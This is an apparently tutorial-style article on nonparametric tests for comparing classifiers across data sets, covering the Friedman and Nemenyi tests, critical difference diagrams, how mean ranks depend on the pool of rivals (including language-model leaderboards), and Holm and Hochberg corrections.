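The signed-rank test ranks the N differences between two classifiers. A mean rank comes from ranking the k classifiers within each data set.

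Tuning m raises the AUC by 0.005 on adult and by 0.063 on lymphography. The signed-rank test gives these gains ranks of 3.5 and 14. In the table above, plain C4.5 is fourth and C4.5+m third on both data sets, so each gain moves C4.5+m up only one place. On breast cancer wisconsin, a gain of 0.017 moves it up three places because the other two versions score in between.

In *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification*, Omidi, Seyfe and Valaee (2026) confuse mean ranks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They write that the test ranks each method on each data set and then computes the mean rank across data sets. The confusion is understandable, because many papers now place classifiers on a diagram by mean rank and use signed-rank tests to decide which to join with a line.

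Baguley, in *Beware the Friedman test!*, argues that the Friedman test extends the sign test, not the signed-rank test, because it discards the sizes of the differences between rows. The two-classifier case supports this, since the difference in mean rank divided by its standard error is then (wins − losses)/√N, the large-sample statistic of the sign test. Baguley gives the Friedman test's efficiency relative to a parametric analysis of normal data as 0.955 × k/(k+1), which is 0.76 for four classifiers and 0.637 for two, the same as the sign test's.

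### The Friedman test

The economist Milton Friedman published his test in 1937. Its null hypothesis is that the classifiers are interchangeable, so that every order in which they can finish on a data set is equally likely. Four classifiers can finish in 24 orders, which gives 24¹⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, equally likely outcomes over 14 independent data sets. The test statistic adds up the squared distances of the mean ranks from their common expected value:

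χ² = 12N/(k(k+1)) × [(R₁ − (k+1)/2)² + … + (R_k − (k+1)/2)²],

where R₁ to R_k are the mean ranks. Demšar prints an algebraically equal version. In the example the distances from 2.5 are 0.643, −0.500, 0.393 and −0.536, their squares add up to 1.105, and the multiplier is 12 × 14/20 = 8.4. The statistic is 9.28.

For large N, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Here it exceeds 7.81, the critical value for three degrees of freedom at the 0.05 level, so the test rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of about 0.026.

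Ties make the ranks vary less than the formula assumes, so the statistic comes out too small. *Relating the Friedman test adjusted for ties, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel mean score test* gives adjustments for ties. The usual one divides the statistic by 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(Nk(k² − 1)), where t is the number of classifiers in each tie. In the C4.5 example, three two-way ties and one four-way tie reduce the divisor to 0.907 and raise the statistic to 10.23 (p = 0.017). SciPy corrects for ties automatically, so its output can differ from a calculation with Demšar's formula.

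Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the chi-square version rejects too rarely, and proposed

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²).

The maximum of χ² is N(k − 1), reached when the classifiers finish in the same order on every data set, so the denominator measures how far the data are from perfect agreement. In the example, F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The critical value from an F distribution with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so this version of the test also rejects the null hypothesis.

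Both versions are approximations. Demšar's rule of thumb for the chi-square version is more than ten data sets and more than five classifiers, but his own example has only four classifiers. SciPy's documentation requires more than six. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Friedman Test* lists exact critical values for small tables. For four classifiers and 14 data sets without ties, they are 7.714 at the 0.05 level and 10.89 at the 0.01 level, so 9.28 is significant only at the 0.05 level.

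The choice of approximation can decide whether the Friedman test gives a significant result. Jan and Shieh (2025), in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures*, reanalyse an experiment on cotton fibres with five treatments in three blocks (a block corresponds to a data set). The Friedman statistic is 8.8, which exceeds York's exact critical value of 8.533 and is therefore significant at the 5% level. The Iman–Davenport p-value of 0.020 is also significant, but the chi-square p-value of 0.066 is not. Jan and Shieh find that the chi-square version becomes more conservative as the number of treatments grows, while the Iman–Davenport version tends to reject slightly too often. Their own F statistic, which has more degrees of freedom in the denominator, has a rejection rate closer to the intended level and gives a p-value of 0.036 for the cotton data.

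Demšar prefers the Friedman test to repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), the parametric method for comparing several averages. ANOVA assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the difference in scores has the same variance for every pair of classifiers, a property called sphericity. He sees no reason to expect either assumption to hold for classifiers on unrelated data sets. In practice, the two tests may often agree. When Friedman compared them on 56 problems in 1940, they disagreed about significance at the 0.05 level on only six.

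As with the signed-rank test, a rejection shows only that the classifiers are not interchangeable, not that their average scores differ. St Laurent and Turk (2013), in *The effects of misconceptions on the properties of Friedman's test*, simulated treatments whose distributions differed in variance or skewness and found that the Friedman test could exceed its nominal Type I error rate when used to detect differences in location.

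### The critical difference

The Friedman test does not identify which classifiers differ. To compare two of them, a researcher needs to know how much their mean ranks can differ by chance.

Under the null hypothesis, a classifier's rank on one data set is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to k, which gives it a variance of (k² − 1)/12. The ranks of two classifiers have a covariance of −(k+1)/12, because a good place for one leaves fewer good places for the other. The variance of the difference between the two ranks is therefore

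2 × (k² − 1)/12 + 2 × (k+1)/12 = k(k+1)/6.

Averaging over N independent data sets divides the variance of the difference between two ranks by N, so the standard error of a difference between two mean ranks is √(k(k+1)/(6N)). For four classifiers and 14 data sets, it is √(20/84) = 0.488.

If the researcher had chosen one pair in advance, a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.96, would be significant at the 0.05 level. But four classifiers form six pairs, and the largest of six gaps exceeds 0.96 by chance much more often than 5% of the time. The Nemenyi test, from Peter Nemenyi's 1963 thesis, takes its threshold from the distribution of the largest gap. For large N, this gap behaves like the range of k independent normal variables, whose distribution statisticians call the Studentized range. The 5% critical value for four variables is 3.633. This value applies to the standard error of a single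 variable, so Demšar divides it by √2 to match the standard error of a difference, which gives 2.569. Two classifiers then differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least

CD = q × √(k(k+1)/(6N))

apart, where CD is the critical difference and q is the adjusted critical value.

| Number of classifiers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi, 0.05 level | 1.960 | 2.343 | 2.569 | 2.728 | 2.850 | 3.031 | 3.164 |
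| Nemenyi, 0.10 level | 1.645 | 2.052 | 2.291 | 2.459 | 2.589 | 2.780 | 2.920 |
| Bonferroni–Dunn, 0.05 level | 1.960 | 2.241 | 2.394 | 2.498 | 2.576 | 2.690 | 2.773 |

For the C4.5 example the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The best and worst mean ranks are 1.179 apart, so no pair differs significantly. At the 0.10 level the critical difference is 1.12, and plain C4.5 is significantly worse than both C4.5+m (a gap of 1.143) and C4.5+m+cf.

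The formula is easy to misapply. *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics that take account of magnitudes, describes q as the Studentized range statistic without mentioning the division by √2. A reader who looked up 3.633 and used it directly would get a critical difference of 1.77 instead of 1.25. *A Nonparallel Support Tensor Machine for Binary Classification* (2025) states the correct formula but reports a critical difference of 0.5081 for six classifiers on 21 data sets, where the formula gives 1.65. The reported value is smaller than one standard error (0.577), so using it as the threshold will make many chance differences appear significant.

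### When the overall test rejects and no pair does

At the 0.05 level, the Friedman test detects a difference among the four versions of C4.5, but the Nemenyi test detects none between any two of them. The results can differ because whether the Nemenyi test detects any difference depends only on the largest gap between mean ranks, whereas the Friedman statistic depends on how far all the mean ranks are from their average.

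The best and worst rank sums differ by 16.5. If the other two classifiers had been midway between them, the Friedman statistic would have been 5.83, which is not significant. If one had tied with the best and the other with the worst, it would have been 11.67. The actual ranks are close to the second arrangement, because the two versions that tune m have mean ranks near 2 and the other two are near 3.

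The experiment crosses tuning m with tuning cf, so the Friedman statistic of 9.28 can be split into 9.01 for tuning m, 0.17 for tuning cf, and 0.10 for their interaction. The Friedman test can use all four columns to detect the effect of m, but each pairwise comparison uses only two. When the Friedman test finds a difference and the follow-up test does not, Demšar attributes this to the follow-up test's lower power and concludes only that some of the algorithms differ. This happened a few times in a thousand in his experiments.

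Cases where the Friedman test rejects the null hypothesis but few pairs of methods differ significantly may be more common when there are few data sets. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of generating explanations on six data sets, using 12 metrics. The Friedman test rejects for 11 of the 12 metrics, but only a few pairs reach significance because the critical difference is 3.68 and no two mean ranks can be more than 6 apart.

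The Nemenyi test can also find a difference when the Friedman test does not. Suppose the four rank sums had been 26, 35, 35 and 44. The largest gap in mean rank would be 18/14 = 1.29, which is significant by the Nemenyi test, but the Friedman statistic would be 6.94, which is not significant. The researcher could then report a difference only if she did not have to pass the Friedman test first. *MARS* treats the Friedman test as compulsory. García, Fernández and colleagues (2010), in *Advanced nonparametric tests for multiple comparisons in the design of experiments*, note that the follow-up tests need only the mean ranks, but consider it more correct to run the Friedman test first. For the Nemenyi test, running the Friedman test first does little except reduce power, because the critical difference already keeps the probability of any false rejection near 5% when all the classifiers are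 interchangeable.

### Comparing with a control

Researchers often want to compare one classifier, the control, with each of the others. That takes k − 1 comparisons instead of k(k − 1)/2. The Bonferroni–Dunn test divides the significance level by k − 1 and uses the corresponding normal critical value in the formula for the critical difference.

With plain C4.5 as the control, there are three comparisons, each tested at the 0.05/3 level. The value of q is 2.394, and the critical difference is 1.168, which Demšar gives as 1.16. The mean rank of C4.5+m+cf is 1.179 better than the control's, which is a significant difference. C4.5+m is 1.143 better, which is not significant. The rank sums of these two versions differ by only half a point, so a tie on one data set could have changed the result. Holm's stepwise procedure, which is more powerful, finds both differences significant.

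The smaller threshold is valid only if the researcher chooses the control before seeing the results. If she picks the worst classifier as the control after looking at the mean ranks, she is in effect comparing all six pairs and needs the Nemenyi threshold.

### Exact p-values

The Nemenyi and Bonferroni–Dunn tests rely on normal approximations, which are least accurate for the small p-values that matter after correcting for many comparisons. Eisinga, Heskes, Pelzer and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, derived the exact distribution of the difference between two rank sums. For four classifiers on one data set, under the null hypothesis, the difference between two ranks is 1, 2 or 3 in a given direction with probability 3/12, 2/12 or 1/12. Combining this distribution across N data sets gives the exact probability of every possible difference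 in rank sums. Their formula works for any number of classifiers and data sets, and the calculation took about half a second for 100 classifiers on 100 data sets.

The error can be large when there are few data sets. Suppose that five classifiers are compared on five data sets, and one always finishes first and another always last. Their rank sums differ by 20. The probability that the first of these classifiers finishes first and the other last on one data set is 1/20, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/20⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The normal approximation gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as much. For 25 classifiers on five data sets, with a Bonferroni correction for all 300 pairs, Eisinga and colleagues found that two rank sums must differ by 83 to be significant under the exact distribution and by 88 under the normal approximation.

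They also reanalysed a comparison of 11 methods for processing genetic measurements, ranked on four performance criteria. One pair of methods differed significantly under the normal approximation, and four pairs did under the exact calculation. Their reviewers questioned whether the four criteria were independent, and an exact p-value does not correct for dependence between them. The exact method can also handle a data set on which some classifiers have no score, provided the scores are missing by design.

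Eisinga and colleagues considered the Studentized range threshold too lenient, particularly when there are more data sets than classifiers. But they compared it with exact p-values for single pairs under a Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary. The University of York's *Critical Values e_α for Multiple Comparisons based on the Friedman Test* gives the error rate for the whole family of pairs. With four classifiers and 14 data sets, the rank sums must differ by at least 18, for an actual error rate of 0.042. Nemenyi's formula gives 17.55, which is equivalent when the sums are whole numbers. For three classifiers, the formula and the table agree for every number of data sets from 3 to 15.

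Both the exact and the approximate tests also lose power because the variance they assume is typically too large when the classifiers differ. This variance, k(k+1)/(6N), from which the standard error comes, is correct only if all the classifiers are interchangeable. For example, a classifier that finishes last on every data set has a rank that does not vary, but the formula still includes variation in its rank.

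### Drawing and reading the diagram

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to present these results in little space. The researcher draws an axis from k to 1, with the best rank on the right, and marks each classifier at its mean rank. She then starts from the best classifier and draws a bar to the farthest one that is less than a critical difference away. She repeats this from the next classifier, and so on, leaving out any bar that lies wholly within another. A line above the axis shows the length of the critical difference. For the C4.5 example at the 0.10 level, the diagram looks like this, with each version labelled by the settings it tunes:

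```
|---------------------|  CD = 1.12

4                   3                   2                   1
+-------------------+-------------------+-------------------+
                 |    |                 ||
                 ======
                      ====================
              plain   cf                m  m+cf
```

No bar joins C4.5 to C4.5+m or C4.5+m+cf, so C4.5 differs significantly from both. C4.5+cf shares a bar with classifiers on both sides. Demšar warns against concluding that it belongs to both groups, because it cannot be equal to two classifiers that differ from each other. The data are insufficient to place it in either group.

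Comparing more models produces more overlap in the diagram. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) used eight data sets to compare eight regression models that learn from data as it arrives. The critical difference at the 0.05 level is 3.71.

| Model | Mean rank | Joined by a bar to |
|---|---|---|
| OLR-WA | 1.250 | every model down to RLS |
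| OLR | 3.875 | all except MBGD |
| PA | 3.875 | all except MBGD |
| LMS | 4.375 | all |
| RLS | 4.875 | all |
| ORR | 5.000 | all except OLR-WA |
| SGD | 5.125 | all except OLR-WA |
| MBGD | 7.625 | every model up to LMS |

The diagram needs three bars, and OLR-WA is significantly better than only three of the other seven methods. At the 0.10 level, the critical difference falls to 3.40. Abu-Shaira and Shi still report no significant difference between OLR-WA and RLS, although the gap of 3.625 between their mean ranks is larger than that.

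A shared bar means that the Nemenyi test did not detect a difference, which can happen because the classifiers are nearly equal or because there are too few data sets. At the 0.05 level a single bar joins all four versions of C4.5, but the signed-rank test, applied to C4.5 and C4.5+m alone, gave a p-value of 0.0085. The results differ because the Nemenyi test ignores the sizes of the differences and corrects for six comparisons.

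Omidi and colleagues treat a shared bar as evidence that methods perform equally well. Their diagram shows no significant differences in accuracy among six methods on time-series data sets with two classes, and they infer that all the methods perform similarly. They draw the same conclusion from only 13 data sets with at least ten classes. With six methods and 13 data sets, the Nemenyi test finds a significant difference between two methods only if their mean ranks, which can run from 1 to 6, are at least 2.09 apart. The six methods' average accuracies on those 13 data sets all lie between 82% and 85%, which is more direct evidence that the methods perform similarly.

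## How mean ranks depend on which other classifiers are included

In a critical difference diagram, the order of two classifiers on the axis and whether a bar joins them both depend partly on which other classifiers are included. These effects follow from how mean ranks are calculated, and a researcher can produce either one by accident or on purpose.

### A mean rank as a sum of loss rates

Since a mean rank is 1 plus the average number of rivals that finish ahead, the researcher can also build it up one rival at a time. Let L(A, X) be A's loss rate against X, meaning the share of data sets on which X beats A, with ties counting as half. Then

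R_A = 1 + the sum of L(A, X) over every other classifier X in the pool.

In Demšar's example, plain C4.5 loses to C4.5+m on 11 of the 14 data sets, to C4.5+cf on 7.5 and to C4.5+m+cf on 11.5, counting each tie as half a loss. These add up to 30 losses, so its mean rank is 1 + 30/14 = 3.143, as in the table.

The gap between two classifiers is therefore

The difference between the mean ranks of classifiers A and B is R_A − R_B = [L(A, B) − L(B, A)] + the sum of [L(A, X) − L(B, X)] over every classifier X other than A and B.

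The first bracket compares A and B directly, and the sign test uses only this comparison. Each further rival adds a term that can favour either classifier. If a rival X beats both A and B on a data set, both drop one place, and if it loses to both, neither moves, so the gap stays the same either way. X changes the gap only if it scores between A and B or ties with one of them. Without ties, the gap on a single data set is therefore one place plus one for each rival in between. A half-point margin with four rivals inside it counts as five places, while a thirty-point margin with none counts as one.

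The Borda count is a voting method, proposed in the eighteenth century, in which each voter ranks the k candidates and a candidate gets k − 1 points for a first place, k − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero. If each data set is a voter, a classifier with mean rank R over N data sets gets N × (k − R) points, so the Borda count and the mean rank put classifiers in the same order. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, point out that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, uses the Borda count. Many leaderboards for language models use the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over data sets. It also gives the same order when there are no ties.

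The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two candidates without regard to the others, unless one voter dictates the result. Mean ranks always produce a consistent order, so the other candidates must be able to influence the comparison. Majority votes between pairs ignore the other candidates, so they can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Signed-rank tests can do the same. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for cycles in MMLU, a test of language models in 57 school and professional subjects. Treating measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters, three at a time, they found cycles in 51 of the subjects. Averaging the raw scores avoids both problems because it uses more than the rankings,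 but it requires commensurable scores.

### Two equal classifiers that differ significantly

Benavoli and colleagues constructed an example with five classifiers and 20 data sets. The accuracies are the same within each half of the collection.

| Classifier | Accuracy, data sets 1–10 | Rank | Accuracy, data sets 11–20 | Rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 80 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2.5 |
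| C | 55 | 4 | 45 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1.5 |

A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten of the 20 data sets. The t-test, the signed-rank test and the sign test all give a p-value of 1. But in the full pool of five classifiers, their mean ranks are 1.5 apart. The Friedman statistic is 48, against a critical value of 9.49, so the researcher goes on to the mean-ranks test. With a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, that test requires a gap of 2.807 × √(5 × 6/(6 × 20)), or 1.40, so it finds a significant difference between A and B.

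The whole gap between the mean ranks of A and B comes from C, D and E. On the first ten data sets, all three score between A and B, so B ranks four places ahead of A. On the other ten, none of them does, so A ranks only one place ahead of B. Each of the three adds half a place to the gap in mean rank.

The mean ranks do contain some information about how A and B compare with the other classifiers. D beats A on every data set, so anyone who has D doesn't need A. B is the best of the five on half of the data sets, so it is worth keeping for data of that kind. In that sense B is more useful than A. But the test reports a difference between A and B, and their scores contain no evidence of one.

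A reviewer of the paper suggested how this could happen in practice. A researcher proposes a new algorithm, A₀, and compares it with an existing algorithm, B, and k weaker versions of A₀. Where B is better than A₀, it finishes one place ahead. Where A₀ is better, its weaker versions may also beat B, and then A₀ finishes k + 1 places ahead. If they all beat B whenever A₀ does, and A₀ wins on a share w of the data sets, its lead in mean rank is w(k + 2) − 1. With three weaker versions, A₀ has the better mean rank if it wins on more than a fifth of the data sets. If it wins on half of 20 data sets, its lead is 1.5 places, which is significant.

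These figures describe the worst case. On data sets where A₀ beats B narrowly, some of the weaker versions will probably lose to B, and A₀'s lead will be smaller. But the bias favours the new method whenever weaker versions rank between A₀ and B more often on data sets where A₀ wins than on those where B wins. Papers often include such versions, each lacking one component, to find out what each component contributes.

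### Twenty wins out of twenty

Including other classifiers can also hide a difference between two classifiers. In the second example from Benavoli and colleagues, the scores on each of 20 data sets come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for A, 1.5 for B, and 5, 6 and 7 for C, D and E. B should beat A on about 86% of data sets. The researcher cares only about A and B, so she tests only that pair, at the 0.05 level without a correction.

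C, D and E almost always take the first three places, so they hardly ever score between A and B, and the gap in mean rank between A and B is about the same as if the two were compared alone. But the threshold for a significant difference rises from 1.96 × √(1/20) = 0.44 with two classifiers to 1.96 × √(5/20) = 0.98 with five. B reaches the first threshold with 15 wins over A. Nineteen wins give a gap of only 0.9, so B has to win on all 20 data sets to reach the second. The power of the sign test is 0.94, and that of the mean-ranks test is 0.046.

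The threshold grows because the formula assumes that every ranking of the classifiers is equally likely, in which case the ranks of A and B would vary across all five places. Benavoli and colleagues object that this assumption no longer holds up, since the researcher runs the follow-up test only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

The problem gets worse in larger pools. With ten classifiers, the critical difference of the Nemenyi test is more than one rank unless there are at least 184 data sets. If no other classifier scores between A and B, B could beat A on all of 183 data sets and the difference would not be significant under the Nemenyi test. With the sign test, 11 wins out of 11 would be significant, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs.

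### Seven classifiers on 54 data sets

The third example uses real results from Benavoli and colleagues, who ran seven classifiers on 54 public data sets. Four of the classifiers are naive Bayes and three extensions of it: hidden naive Bayes, locally weighted naive Bayes, and averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE). The others are J48 (an implementation of C4.5), its variant J48 graft, and random forest.

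Hidden naive Bayes beats plain naive Bayes on 37 data sets, loses on 16 and ties on one. When the two are ranked with J48 and AODE, their mean ranks differ by 3.06 standard errors, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 2.64 for four classifiers. If J48 graft replaces AODE, the difference falls to 2.46 standard errors and is no longer significant. To show where the change comes from, the table uses the published accuracies and divides the rank-sum lead of hidden naive Bayes over naive Bayes according to the loss-rate formula.

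| Source of the lead | Pool with AODE | Pool with J48 graft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison (37 wins − 16 losses) | 21 | 21 |
| J48 | 6 | 6 |
| AODE or J48 graft | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 33 |
| Needed for significance | 35.4 | 35.4 |

AODE often scores between its two relatives, usually with hidden naive Bayes ahead. J48 graft behaves almost exactly like J48. The direct comparison between the two classifiers accounts for only about half of the lead in the first pool, and that part alone would not be enough for significance in either pool.

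The experimenters then repeated the test for each pair of classifiers in every pool of four, five or six classifiers that contains both. The difference between hidden and plain naive Bayes is significant in seven of the ten pools of four, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six. The difference between plain and locally weighted naive Bayes is significant in nine of the ten pools of four and five of the ten pools of five. For two other pairs, the verdict in one or two of the ten pools of four differs from the verdict in the rest. For the remaining 17 of the 21 pairs, the verdict is the same in all pools of the same size.

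So most verdicts in this experiment did not depend on the pool, and those that changed were for pairs close to the threshold. Any test has borderline cases, but these verdicts changed even though the two classifiers' own results were the same in every pool. The signed-rank test's p-value for hidden against plain naive Bayes is 0.0002 whatever other classifiers are included. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend the signed-rank test or the sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs.

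### False alarms among equal classifiers

The Nemenyi test limits the probability of a false rejection to 5% when all the classifiers in the pool are interchangeable, but if all but one are equal, the probability of a false rejection among the equal ones can exceed 5%. Michael Fligner pointed this out in 1984, and Benavoli and colleagues repeat it.

An example with three classifiers shows why. Suppose that A and B are equally good, but on each data set one of them does very well and the other badly, with even chances, and C always finishes between them. The ranks of A and B then differ by +2 or −2 on every data set, so the variance of the difference is 4. The formula for three classifiers assumes a variance of k(k+1)/6 = 2. The test therefore uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of √2, and with many data sets it finds a significant difference between A and B about 10% of the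 time.

This pattern is extreme, and a classifier that always finished first or last would make false alarms rarer. But the researcher can't tell from the formula which case she is in. The signed-rank test on A and B alone would keep its 5% false alarm rate here, because their differences are symmetric.

### Reversing the order

Changing the pool can also reverse the order of two classifiers. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues showed this on 108 data sets from the UCR archive, the standard collection for time series classification. DrCIF, which combines decision trees built on intervals of each series, had a worse mean rank than InceptionTime, an ensemble of neural networks, when the pool included a weaker neural network called ResNet. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime. The difference between the two also went from not significant to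 significant, even though they tested it with a signed-rank test, because the Holm correction also depends on the pool.

Their second demonstration used artificial classifiers. They made weakened copies of DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, both tree ensembles, by averaging each one's accuracy on each data set with that of Catch22, a much simpler classifier. When the pool includes the copy of TS-CHIEF, DrCIF ranks below TS-CHIEF. When the copy of DrCIF replaces it, DrCIF ranks above TS-CHIEF and the difference becomes significant. The original beats its copy on every data set where it beats Catch22, but a competitor will lose to the copy on some of those data sets.

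Readers can follow a reversal step by step in the win counts that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues published for five other classifiers. ROCKET, which applies thousands of random filters to each series, beats H-InceptionTime, a modified InceptionTime, on 51 data sets, loses on 49 and ties on eight. The table shows how many of the 108 data sets each of them loses, counting each tie as half a loss.

| Rival | Losses of ROCKET | Losses of H-InceptionTime |
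|---|---|---|
| Each other | 53 | 55 |
| ResNet | 35.5 | 33 |
| InceptionTime | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| MultiROCKET | 68 | 66 |
| Total | 203 | 200.5 |
| Mean rank | 2.880 | 2.856 |

When only ROCKET and H-InceptionTime are compared, ROCKET has the better mean rank. Adding ResNet puts H-InceptionTime ahead by half a data set. Adding InceptionTime makes no difference, and adding MultiROCKET, an improved ROCKET, extends H-InceptionTime's lead. The reversal is unimportant because the two are nearly level by any measure (the signed-rank p-value is 0.75), but a reader who takes the order on the axis literally would draw opposite conclusions with and without ResNet.

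The loss-rate formula also implies that adding one classifier changes the gap between two others' mean ranks by at most the share of data sets on which the new classifier ranks between them. A lead of one full place can therefore be reversed by adding several classifiers, but not by adding just one.

HELM, a language-model benchmark from Stanford University, ranked models by mean win rate over 16 groups of tasks. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that its two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the pool included Cohere Medium, a smaller and weaker model. They consider this the expected case, because developers usually release a model in several sizes. The sizes have similar strengths and the largest is the best at nearly everything, so it gains wins by beating the smaller ones.

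They give an example with three tasks. One model scores 10, 10 and 10, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second wins two of the three tasks and has the better mean rank. If a third model joins with 9, 9 and 9, the first two tie at a mean rank of 5/3, because the second model now ranks last on the third task. Adding a fourth model that scores just below the third would put the first model in the lead. Perlitz and colleagues note that a developer could do this deliberately by submitting many near-copies of its own model, each slightly worse.

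Reversals happen more easily when few rankings are averaged. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of 15 language models on three measures (accuracy, speed and length of output) for one MMLU subject. Claude-3-Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. With only three rankings, moving one place on one measure changes the average by a third of a place, so this rate is probably much higher than it would be in a comparison over dozens of data sets.

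### When the standing within a field is what matters

A mean rank still accurately describes how a classifier did against a particular set of rivals. (R − 1)/(k − 1) is its average loss rate, the chance that a randomly chosen rival beats it on a randomly chosen data set. For H-InceptionTime in the pool of five, this is 46%. The figure is useful if the reader cares about that particular pool. The organizer of a competition with a fixed list of entrants needs to rank only those entrants. An engineer choosing from the six classifiers that her company's software supports is in a similar position, provided that none of the six is there only as a weak baseline. In both cases, the choice of pool did not depend on the results.

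In other comparisons, an author picks the rivals for her own method, or an open leaderboard ranks whatever models people upload. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of a suite called BIG-Bench Hard, but they came from only 718 accounts, many of which had uploaded several close variants. An average loss rate over that pool gives the most weight to the accounts that uploaded the most models.

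Mean ranks are also harder to rig than mean scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues asked how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

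| Benchmark | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 (28%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 (54%) | 22 (92%) |

A perfect score on a task where a model was weak adds a lot to its average, so a few such tasks can be enough to put it on top. In a ranking, the same score is worth no more than first place on that task. Ranking gives less protection against some strong models, though. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach the top under the mean score by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with one (5%) under the mean win rate.

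The calculation holds the pool fixed, so it does not account for the near-copies that Perlitz and colleagues warned about. A developer who can add entries may be able to manipulate a leaderboard of mean ranks more easily than one of mean scores, because extra entries do not change existing entries' mean scores. HELM's maintainers first used the mean win rate because their tasks use different measures, whose scales cannot sensibly be averaged. For a 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, they changed to the mean score, explaining that win rates depend on the pool and are sensitive to small variations in scores.

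## Testing every pair and correcting for many tests

The mean-ranks test's result for two classifiers can depend on which other classifiers are included, so Benavoli and colleagues recommend a signed-rank test for each pair instead. Testing every pair of k classifiers takes k(k−1)/2 tests, which is six for four classifiers, 21 for seven and 780 for 40. At the 0.05 level, each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection if the two classifiers are equally good. Demšar describes a hypothetical paper that uses t-tests to compare all 21 pairs of seven algorithms and lists the significant differences. If all seven were equally good, the list would still have about one entry on average.

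The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. At the 0.05 level, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, for six independent tests and 66% for 21. Tests on pairs of classifiers are not independent, because each classifier appears in several of them, and this lowers the rate a little. For four equally good classifiers with normally distributed scores, the rate across all six pairs is about 20%.

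### Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m. The probability of at least one false rejection is at most the sum of the probabilities for each test, which is then at most m × α/m = α. This limit holds however the tests depend on one another, contrary to a criticism Demšar repeats that the correction is weak because it assumes independent hypotheses. The correction is conservative because the limit is often well above the true probability.

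The statistician Sture Holm published a less conservative procedure in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m−1), and so on, up to α for the largest.
3. Reject each null hypothesis whose p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and retain that hypothesis and all the later ones.

Demšar uses it to compare plain C4.5, the control, with its three tuned versions. Each p-value comes from the gap in mean rank divided by the gap's standard error, 0.488.

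| Compared with C4.5 | z | p-value | Holm threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

C4.5+m is significantly better than the control only under Holm's procedure, and that result depends on first rejecting the hypothesis for C4.5+m+cf. If the p-value for C4.5+m+cf had been 0.018, the researcher would have had to stop there and retain both hypotheses, even though the p-value for C4.5+m, 0.019, is below its threshold of 0.025.

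Holm's procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. To see why, suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, and consider the true one with the smallest p-value. At most m − m₀ false hypotheses can come before it, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. A false rejection can therefore occur only if the smallest of the m₀ p-values is at most α/m₀, which by the Bonferroni argument has probability at most α. Holm's procedure rejects everything that the Bonferroni correction rejects and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

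Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, the researcher rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. With two p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure rejects nothing because 0.03 is above 0.025, while Hochberg's rejects both because 0.04 is below 0.05. In the C4.5 example the two procedures agree. Hochberg's procedure, and a more complicated one by Hommel, can exceed the intended error rate for some kinds of dependence between tests. Demšar cites a comparison that found little practical difference between these two procedures and Holm's.

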